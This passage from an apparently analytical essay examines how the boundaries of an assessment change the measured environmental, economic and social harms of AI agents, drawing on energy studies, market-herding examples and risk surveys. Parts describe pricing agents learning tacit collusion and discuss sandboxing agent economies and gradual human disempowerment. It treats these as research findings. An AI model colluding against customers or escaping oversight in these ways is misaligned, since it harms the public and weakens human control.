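The water agent can harm living things by releasing badly treated water. Generating its electricity and mining the metals for its chips can also harm them. If many utilities adopt similar agents, cheaper treatment may lead people to use more water. Ecological harm can therefore come from the agent's own actions, from building and running it, or from wider changes in what people produce and consume, but few scopes include all three.

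| Scope | Building and running the agent | The agent's actions | Wider changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, tools and systems the agent can access | No | Only changes to those systems | No |
| Permitted operating conditions | No | The conditions it acts in, but not the places its effects reach | No |
| Everything the agent can change, directly or through others | Electricity while it runs | Yes | In principle, but one agent's share is tiny |
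| The agent's life cycle as a product | Yes | No | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues' systemic layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no outer limit |

Hardware manufacturing is the hardest part to fit into a definition of the environment. If an agent's environment is whatever can affect the agent or be affected by it, the mine that supplied copper for its server hardly belongs, because the copper was mined before the agent first acted. The agent's electricity use does belong, since the agent draws power whenever it acts and often decides how many attempts to make. An analyst who wants to include the mine has to ask what it took to make the product, as well as what the agent can do.

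### Life-cycle boundaries

A life-cycle assessment adds up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes, from mining to disposal. For greenhouse gases, a simple version for one request to an AI system is

F = e × g + (M + D) / N,

where e is the electricity per request, g the emissions per unit of electricity, M and D the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, and N the number of requests the hardware serves in its lifetime. Each term depends on a choice of boundary.

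In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the energy e, in watt-hours (Wh), for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025. They reported it under a narrow accounting, similar to that of earlier studies, and under a fuller one.

| Component | Narrow | Full |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
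| Ordinary processors and memory | Excluded | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | Excluded | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | Excluded | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The value for the chips differs between the two accountings because the narrow one samples only the most efficient tenth of data centres. The full figure still omits training the model, storing data, the networks outside the data centre, and the user's phone or computer. Elsworth and colleagues exclude outside networks and users' devices because Google doesn't control them. This rule is sensible for a company choosing what to improve, but the resulting figure doesn't measure a prompt's total harm to the natural environment.

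The carbon figure depends on another choice. Elsworth and colleagues use a value of g that credits Google for the clean energy it buys, 94 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The grids that supplied the electricity averaged 345 grams. Google's hardware and direct emissions add about 0.010 grams per prompt, so the total is

0.24 × 0.094 + 0.010 ≈ 0.033 grams

with the credit, and

0.24 × 0.345 + 0.010 ≈ 0.093 grams

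without it. The credit rewards a company for paying for clean power, but an assessor who wants to know what the local power stations emitted needs the larger number. Similarly, the reported 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use.

### What the typical prompt leaves out

The main criticism of such figures is that people use them to estimate total electricity use. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical prompt, because a few very heavy prompts would pull up the average. But an organisation's total use is the average multiplied by the number of requests, so it includes the heavy prompts. If nine requests use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth uses 3.24 Wh, the total is 5.4 Wh, while ten times the median is only 2.4 Wh.

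Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled this effect for Australian universities with a similar skew, in which the heaviest tenth of requests used roughly 60% of the electricity. They also allowed for the extra model calls that one visible prompt can trigger. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts missed about 70% of the modelled electricity at present levels of use and 93% in a scenario for 2030. In that scenario, a university with 20,000 students uses an average of 287 megawatt-hours a year, with a range of 42 to 831. These results depend on assumptions about workloads and undisclosed hardware, and they too exclude training and chip manufacture.

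Low figures for simple queries are probably about right. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query and found that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. It also estimated that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones.

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* notes that the reassuringly low energy figures per prompt seem hard to reconcile with AI's total energy use. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* works through the International Energy Agency's (IEA) arithmetic. Ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Data centres dedicated to AI used 155 TWh in 2025, so text queries would account for about 2% of that.

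Google's figures give an even smaller share. The same ten billion queries would use 0.4 TWh under the narrow accounting and 0.9 TWh under the full one, both less than 1% of the 155 TWh. Counting idle machines and cooling therefore changes the total much less than counting the data centres' other work. Ritchie suggests this work may include training, video generation, and AI built into search, advertising and social media, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

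### The electricity an agent uses

For agents, even the unit of measurement is difficult, because an agent may fail and try again. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, charge every attempt to the goal it was meant to achieve. If E is the energy spent on a set of goals and Nₛ the number that end in a correct result, their measure is

energy per successful goal = E / Nₛ.

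In one run, a small model failed twice at a logic problem and finished on the third attempt, after 21 calls. The whole run used 487 joules, or about 0.14 Wh. Counting only the last attempt gives 159 joules, and the average per call is 23 joules.

Panigrahy and colleagues measured the energy used on 11,621 goals, using eight models on three kinds of computer. Per successful goal, agents used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy as a single call to the same model. They used more in 41 of 45 comparisons. In the other four, the agent used a calculator for a calculation that the model on its own usually got wrong. An agent can therefore save energy, but mainly where a single call rarely works. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compared set-ups for software development, also found that heavier agent workflows generally used more energy and rarely brought a matching gain in performance.

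The line between agent and environment also affects the assessed harm. In Panigrahy and colleagues' experiments, the model ran on a separate server, so metering only the agent's own process captured about 5% of the energy. An assessor who counted the model as part of the agent would have included the other 95%.

These were small tests on local machines, so their energy figures do not carry over to a large data centre. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists for agents' energy use and that existing trackers cannot follow a task spread over several models. Estimates from ordinary use are rough but much larger. *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates that eight weeks of work with the coding agent Claude Code used around 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, as much as about 700,000 median Gemini prompts at 0.24 Wh each.

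According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but agent, reasoning and video tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more than a simple text query. In April 2026 the IEA expected the energy use of data centres of all kinds to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA's November projection is roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies.

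### Damage that electricity figures do not measure

Analysts can easily add up electricity use and carbon emissions, but much of the damage from hardware depends on where it happens. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment from the German Informatics Society, traces the materials in a standard server, which include about 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, a kilogram of copper and 60 grams of tin. Studies of the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung, a major source of tin, link tin mining to poorer water quality, fewer species and dying coral.

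A carbon account leaves out ecosystem damage such as dead coral. If it includes the hardware's emissions, how large they look depends on the rest of the account's boundary. Schön and colleagues cite estimates that hardware made up 22% of the emissions from developing the language model BLOOM, and 11% for Mistral's Large 2. For the median Gemini prompt, hardware and direct emissions are about 30% of the total if Google gets credit for its clean energy and 11% if it doesn't, even though the chips are the same in both calculations.

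Suppose the water agent carries out 50 tasks a day at 50 Wh each, which comes to about 900 kWh a year. A treatment plant that processes 100 cubic metres of water an hour and uses 0.5 kWh on each would consume 438,000 kWh a year. If the agent's decisions raised or lowered the plant's consumption by 1%, the effect would be nearly five times the agent's own electricity use. A utility that wants to reduce its electricity use should therefore examine how the agent's decisions affect the plant before looking for a smaller model.

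### Harm through the agent's actions

A life-cycle assessment of the agent would count the 900 kWh it uses but not a spill, which can start just because a sensor reads too low. An assessment can also miss harm from an agent that manages irrigation. The agent may have permission only to open valves, and its sensors may show that the crop has exactly the right amount of water while a wetland downstream dries out. The assessment includes the harm to the wetland only if its scope extends downstream.

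Some damage also takes years to appear. Suppose a fishing company lets an agent set its yearly catch, H, from a stock of B tonnes. In a standard simple model of a fishery, next year's stock is

B + rB(1 − B/K) − H,

where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is how fast a small stock grows. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year, which is the most it ever can. An agent that overestimates K might set the catch at 120.

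After one year the stock is 480 tonnes, a fall of 4% that a survey could easily miss. After five years it is 395 tonnes. In the fourteenth year, fewer than 120 tonnes are left to catch. The company lands the same amount every year until then, so its sales figures don't show the decline. An assessment that covered only one year would find almost no harm, even if it included the fish stock in the agent's environment and counted every dead fish as a loss.

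People have long overfished without AI agents, so an assessor should compare the catches the agent sets with those a person would have set. The agent's catches might do less harm, but the assessor can make this comparison only if the scope includes the fish stock.

### Changes in what people produce and consume

Now suppose the agent sets every catch correctly, but fishing becomes so cheap that companies send boats to waters they used to leave alone. This could harm ecosystems even if the agent uses very little electricity. Schön and colleagues call harms of this kind systemic environmental risks, which they define as "emergent, cross-sector harms to climate, biodiversity, freshwater, and broader socioecological systems" that come mainly from building AI into the economy, society and physical infrastructure. Their definition does not include AI's direct use of resources, so even a perfect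 life-cycle assessment could leave out all of these risks.

Schön and colleagues based their assessment on a review of academic and other literature, and on six interviews between August and October 2025. They arrange what they found on three levels:

- Structural conditions shape how people develop AI. They include the concentration of power in a few companies, weak governance, market pressure and technical opacity.
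- Amplification mechanisms spread the harm. Rebound effects and path dependencies are the main examples.
- Impacts are the harms that people can observe, such as depleted resources, toxic pollution, the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and ecosystems and communities that recover less well from shocks.

A rebound effect occurs when making something cheaper or more efficient leads people to use more of it. If efficiency cuts the resources per unit by a share s and use then grows by a share g, total consumption is

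(1 − s)(1 + g)

times what it was. Panigrahy and colleagues mention a case with money in place of energy. The ride-hailing company Uber saw its price per token (the unit of text that models process) halve in a year while its use grew by 450%. Its spending on tokens would then be 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 times as high. Only the growth that the lower price caused is a rebound, however. Some of Uber's growth would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can read the split from the totals.

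A path dependency is a choice that makes alternatives harder to adopt later. If a water utility lets its agent run its waterworks for ten years and designs its new pumps around the agent, returning to a simpler system may cost more than tolerating the agent's faults.

The three case studies cover agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management, with two interviews for each. Oil and gas is the clearest example of a harm that a product's footprint would leave out. If AI made oil cheaper to extract and people burned more as a result, the extra emissions could far exceed the data centre's, but they would appear in other companies' accounts.

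Schön and colleagues openly acknowledge that this method can establish little. The first author alone selected the literature, the interviews only illustrate the framework, and the method does not estimate how common or how large the harms are. It is a good way to find questions, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular system does more harm than good, partly because Schön and colleagues concentrate on AI's risks, though they acknowledge its potential benefits.

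Counting AI's benefits could change the assessed harm. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, compared with a future without that growth. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. Both estimates are uncertain and their percentages have slightly different bases, so it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower energy use overall. The 13 exajoules, about 3,600 TWh, is nearly four times what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. An assessment limited to data centres could therefore leave out the larger part of AI's effect on energy use, whether good or bad.

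Schön and colleagues recommend requiring assessments of both life-cycle and systemic risks before a company releases a model or deploys it on a large scale. Life-cycle risks are easier to assess because the company has most of the data. To assess systemic risks, a developer would have to predict what thousands of customers will do, and a single utility's contribution would be too small to detect. A government body that can look at a whole industry is probably better placed to make that assessment.

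### What the Safety Reports include

Governments have an international assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, but its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), does not cover the natural environment. Its chapter on risks has eight sections. Four concern malicious use: criminal activity and generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Two concern malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control), and two concern "systemic risks" to the labour market and human autonomy. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had a wider scope that also included environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright.

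Bengio and colleagues focus the new edition on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis of these risks is especially valuable because so much about them is uncertain. They also want to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and to follow the emphasis on frontier risks in the declaration from the 2023 summit that led to the report.

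There is a good case for this. A report that covers everything is likely to cover much of it thinly. Specialists such as the IEA already publish detailed projections of data centres' electricity use, while nobody has comparable statistics on loss of control. Experts on cyberattacks and biological weapons may also have little to add about tin mining.

But the stated focus does not clearly exclude the natural environment. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in capabilities to letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. That takes more electricity, so AI's electricity use is growing at the frontier too, and researchers have only begun to measure how agents add to it. Ecological harm also cannot have lost its section for being too gradual or too diffuse, since the same is true of effects on the labour market, which kept theirs.

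The division of labour also depends on others assessing what is left out. Bengio and colleagues name human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as the broader concerns that other assessments consider, and mention the natural environment only in the footnote. The IEA covers electricity, but an energy agency is not an obvious source for an account of fisheries or wetlands.

Narrowing the scope this way is defensible in a report that states its focus openly, as this one does. It causes more trouble when others use the eight headings as a checklist, because none of them would lead a utility to consider how its agent's electricity use, hardware or mistakes affect other species.

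## How scope changes the assessed harm to economies and societies

An assessor who only reads the water agent's logs and tests its proposals will seldom find harm to an economy or a society, because that harm usually comes from many agents that share a model, a supplier or a market. Suppose 40 utilities in a region each use an agent to order chlorine, and each agent misreads 5% of the notices it receives. If the agents run on different models and make their mistakes independently, the chance that seven or more misread the same notice is about 0.3%. If they run on one model and always make the same mistakes, there is a 5% chance that all 40 misread it. In both cases, each utility would measure a 5% error rate in its own tests.

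### A shortage in a well-supplied market

Agents can also cause harm together without misreading anything. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents could create a price bubble in an electricity market. A favourable forecast leads some agents to buy, which raises the price slightly. Other agents and people then buy because the price is rising. Trade publications report the rise, which attracts more buyers.

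The same sequence could occur in the chlorine market. Suppose each of the 40 utilities uses 10 tonnes a week and the region's only supplier can make 420. The supplier fills orders as they arrive, and any it can't fill lapse.

| Week | News that reaches the agents | Each agent orders | Total ordered | Utilities that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chlorine plant may close for repairs | 11 tonnes | 440 tonnes | 1 |
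| 2 | The price is up and some deliveries failed | 12 tonnes | 480 tonnes | 5 |
| 3 | The trade press reports a shortage | 13 tonnes | 520 tonnes | 7 |

By the third week, seven utilities get no chlorine, although the supplier makes 20 tonnes a week more than all 40 utilities use. The unused chlorine is in the other utilities' tanks. Once those tanks are full, the agents will order less than the utilities use, and the price will probably collapse.

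Each agent could pass its own assessment. Suppose every utility lets its agent order up to 15 tonnes at a time and has room to store the extra. An assessor who tells the agent about a possible shortage will probably approve of an order for 13 tonnes, since running out of chlorine is much worse than having too much. If the assessor also simulates the market, with the other 39 utilities ordering as usual, the total comes to 403 tonnes and every utility gets a delivery. The shortage starts only when six agents have raised their orders to 13 tonnes and a seventh does the same, taking the total from 418 to 421 tonnes.

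The number of agents also affects how far the orders rise. Suppose that whenever total orders rise by a tonne, each agent adds a tonnes to its next order. With n agents, an initial rise of x tonnes leads to a further rise of nax, then (na)²x, and so on. If na is less than 1, the total rise is

x + nax + (na)²x + … = x / (1 − na).

If a is 0.02, each agent adds only 20 kilograms. With 10 identical agents in the market, the total rise is 1.25 times the initial one, and with 40 of the same agents it is five times. With 50 of them, na equals 1 and orders keep rising until the utilities run out of money or storage.

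There is good evidence that traders can behave like this. Darius and colleagues cite research that found traders in energy markets following each other during the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers also think that automated trading caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly and severely. But those traders were people and much simpler programs, so the evidence supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how often language-model agents would trigger it.

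### Risks that arise from interaction

Darius and colleagues define systemic risks as risks of events that significantly impair a system of people and technology, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. They concentrate on risks that emerge from interaction between agents and that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of single agents. To identify these risks, they reviewed earlier research and worked through two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare administration.

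They classify the patterns they found with an older typology of emergent behaviour by Fromm, which is based mainly on feedback. A mechanical watch has none, because the movement of the hands does not change how the gears behave. In a market, agents' orders change the price and the price changes their next orders. Such a system can be stable if some of the feedback dampens changes, but it becomes unstable if all of it reinforces them. Social media and public administration have many feedback loops at once, which makes them harder to predict. For the chlorine market, the typology suggests adding some dampening as a practical remedy. The utilities could agree, for example, that no agent may raise its order while its tank is more than half full.

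Another pattern from the electricity scenario is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement. One company's pricing agent tries a small increase. A competitor's agent detects the change and raises its own price, because it can earn more without losing customers. The first agent learns that the increase was profitable and keeps it. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which learning agents set prices for competing charging stations. On an index of tacit collusion, the results ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which Darius and colleagues consider moderate.

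Collusion is harder to find than herding if each company counts only its own losses. A utility that runs out of chlorine has a good reason to investigate, but a company whose agent has learned to collude sees higher profits and would record the agent as a success in its assessment. The loss falls on customers, so assessors can see it only if they also count what customers paid.

### Agent economies and how far to seal them off

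If agents can destabilise a market, one possible safeguard is to give them a separate one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. People may design such an economy, or it may develop unplanned as they adopt agents. It may also be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other.

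Tomašev and colleagues expect that, if present trends continue, a large and highly permeable agent economy will develop by accident. If it were fully permeable, the agents would be taking part in the existing economy, and a flash crash among them could cause widespread financial harm. A completely sealed economy would be safe, but nothing the agents did in it could benefit anyone outside. The paper therefore explores partial insulation. For example, agents could trade in their own currency, and regulators could control its exchange for ordinary money, with some human oversight.

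This would work better for some markets than for others. Agents could use a separate currency to bargain over delivery times, and a crash in that currency might do little harm. But the chlorine still has to arrive, and in the example the harm came from missed deliveries. Having a person check each order would slow the cascade, if that person could see what the other utilities were ordering.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. In the chlorine market, a utility that made its agent wait for approval would order later than the others and so be more likely to get nothing. All 40 utilities might prefer a rule that made everyone wait, but none would gain by adopting it alone.

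An agent economy could also harm people without crashing. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users than less capable ones. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people can, so small advantages could add up to considerable inequality. An assessor who assessed each assistant separately might find that the weaker one was competent and the stronger one served its user well, and would see the inequality only by comparing the two users' deals.

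*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers what groups of agents might be able to do. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth combine the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in such a group. If so, testing each agent separately could miss dangerous capabilities that the group has.

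Its proposed safeguards include separating agent markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having people check outputs before they affect real systems. These proposals are untested, and the water agent would be of little use to the utility if cut off from the waterworks. Monitoring what groups of agents can do together seems easier to adopt, because it doesn't require disconnecting them.

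### Work and human autonomy

If the water agent takes over ordering and the utility dismisses two clerks, the utility's accounts will show a saving. The clerks' losses appear only in an assessment that counts losses to people outside the company. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had not yet visibly affected total employment, although there were signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for automated ones. Agents have improved a great deal since the researchers collected that evidence, so it is a poor guide to the next few years.

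The size of the harm also depends on whether the assessor subtracts other people's gains. A participant in the survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 and lose a year's work. The loss is $100 billion, which reaches the survey's threshold for a catastrophe, even though society as a whole might be flourishing. An assessment should report both the loss and the net effect. The net effect alone would conceal the loss to the engineers, who may receive none of the gains, while the loss alone would make almost any large improvement in productivity look like a disaster.

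Human autonomy is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept outputs without enough scrutiny. A single utility can use drills to check its own operators for this, but it won't learn from them that operators at the other 39 utilities have also lost their skills. If the shared model failed, no other utility could lend it an experienced operator.

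### Shared information and public institutions

Agents can damage the information that people rely on even if each message looks harmless. Darius and colleagues warn that when AI systems supply each other with training data, errors can accumulate and the quality of all the systems may decline. They also describe an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who built a simple social network whose only users were agents based on language models. The network had no algorithm to recommend posts, but the agents still formed conflicting echo chambers.

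The experiment shows that echo chambers can form without a recommendation algorithm, at least in a simulation. It is less clear why they formed, but the agents may have been imitating people, since language models learn from human writing, including much online argument. Whatever the cause, an assessor who read only one agent's posts could easily miss an echo chamber, because it is a pattern in who responds to whom.

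The welfare scenario concerns trust in public institutions. A benefits agency's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high risk, perhaps because of the applicant's neighbourhood. Agents at other agencies receive the mark and use it in their own decisions, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. If three agencies judged independently and each wrongly marked 10% of honest applicants, 0.1% of them would get all three marks, compared with 10% if two of the agencies copied the first.

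The agencies then investigate the marked people more often and find more irregularities among them, which seems to justify the marks. To avoid the scrutiny, some people stop applying for benefits. The agents may treat the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the government may cut the budget. Darius and colleagues expect the people affected to lose trust in the state and eventually to withdraw from the system or resist it.

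This scenario is partly based on real systems. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, only in poor neighbourhoods. A Royal Commission called Australia's automated debt-collection scheme, Robodebt, "neither fair nor legal". Both cases show that automated decisions can do serious harm and destroy trust. Neither involved a network of AI agents, so the later steps of the scenario remain a prediction.

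### The argument for a gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and co-authors (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control over their societies without any AI system rebelling or even malfunctioning. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, thought and consent.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in all of these roles, and competition rewards organisations that replace them.
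3. As organisations need people less, strikes, consumer choices and votes lose some of their power.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep or recover influence in the others.
5. People could therefore gradually lose most of their influence, even if every agent does what its user wants.

The first premise is only that societies look after people partly because they depend on them, which is hard to deny. A critic could point out that rich countries spend a great deal on retired people, whose work they don't need, for reasons that include law, family feeling and moral conviction. But retired people can vote, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to need them one day.

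The second premise faces an economic objection. Even if AI becomes better at every task, people may still have work in the tasks where its advantage is smallest, and customers may prefer human teachers or nurses. Governments can also reserve some decisions for people. These factors make complete replacement less likely, but they do not guarantee that the remaining work will pay enough to live on or give people much influence.

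The third premise is weaker for votes than for strikes. Workers can't achieve anything by striking once nobody needs their labor, but their votes still count as much as anyone else's. People could also keep economic power by owning shares in AI companies. A defender of the premise can reply that governments may find it easier to ignore voters even if people keep the right to vote. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and needs few human officials or soldiers, has less reason to worry about public anger. How much a government would ignore voters probably depends on the country's institutions.

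The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because influence in one area can also help people regain it in another. Dutch campaigners took SyRI to court and won, and a public inquiry exposed Robodebt. AI might also make it easier for people to understand what their government is doing and to organise against it. But both corrections came after years of harm and relied on judges and officials who were independent of the systems they examined. If AI had replaced many of those people too, correction would have been harder.

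The outcome is therefore possible, but the premises do not show that it is likely or how quickly it would happen. Assessing agents individually would provide little warning, because each replacement could save money and satisfy its users. A time horizon of a year or two would also be far too short to reveal the trend.

### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 risks, but experts rated severity only for the risks within their expertise. The number qualified to rate each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

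For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses by 2030. The financial threshold is a hundred times the one in California's SB 53. The table shows the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm for the main economic, social and environmental risks.

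| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 11% | 11% |

The 17% figure for environmental harm needs confirmation because it comes from the trade publication PPC Land, which misreports another of the survey's results. The exact order of the risks means little because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

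Under business as usual, the risks most likely to be catastrophic were dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Mitigations reduced both to 12%, the same as environmental harm. Power centralisation and inequality were the only other risks to stay above 10%. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to market structure and the distribution of gains, which developers can't change by making a model safer.

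The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable than about how likely a catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a minimum share equalled the median. They give that minimum as 60% in one place and 50% in another. By this standard, the experts agreed on 81% of the pairs of a group and a risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

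Part of that difference may come from the consensus test. If the median is the highest point on the scale, at least half the ratings must equal it, but this need not be true of a median in the middle. Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus test to severity, and they report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The percentages are best treated as the beliefs of concerned specialists. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. But the survey may understate slow social harms, because it covers only five years and a gradual change is harder to match to a threshold than an attack is. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose the risks that concerned them most, but twentieth for severity.

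### Whether these harms belong in an agent's assessment

Some people would leave society-wide harms out of an agent's assessment. The chlorine shortage required many agents and a supplier, so no agent could have caused it alone, and a single utility could neither estimate its likelihood nor prevent it. Unemployment and public trust likewise seem to be matters for policy analysis. One participant in the survey argued that mine owners, unions and governments should be responsible for lost coal-mining jobs, rather than makers of solar cells.

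This is mostly right about who should act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey by its organisers, suggests that some risks may call for not only technical safeguards but also competition policy and labour protections, which a water utility can't provide.

But if every assessor leaves these harms to policy analysts, nobody may assess them. Analysts need to know how many utilities use the same model and how strongly their agents react to a shortage, but only the utilities and their suppliers have that information. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share a responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them.

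The reply is a convincing argument for collecting information, though it does not make the utility responsible for the whole market. The utility can measure how much its agent adds to an order when total orders rise, the quantity a in the chlorine example. A value of 0.02 would look harmless to the utility, but a regulator who knew that 50 such agents were buying from the same supplier would see that na had reached 1. The developer could also run 50 copies of the agent in one simulated market before releasing it.

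There is no similar measurement for unemployment or a gradual loss of influence. The utility could still record which jobs and decisions it has handed to the agent, and whether a person can take them back. A labour ministry could add up these records across an industry, but it would need other data to find out what happened to the clerks.
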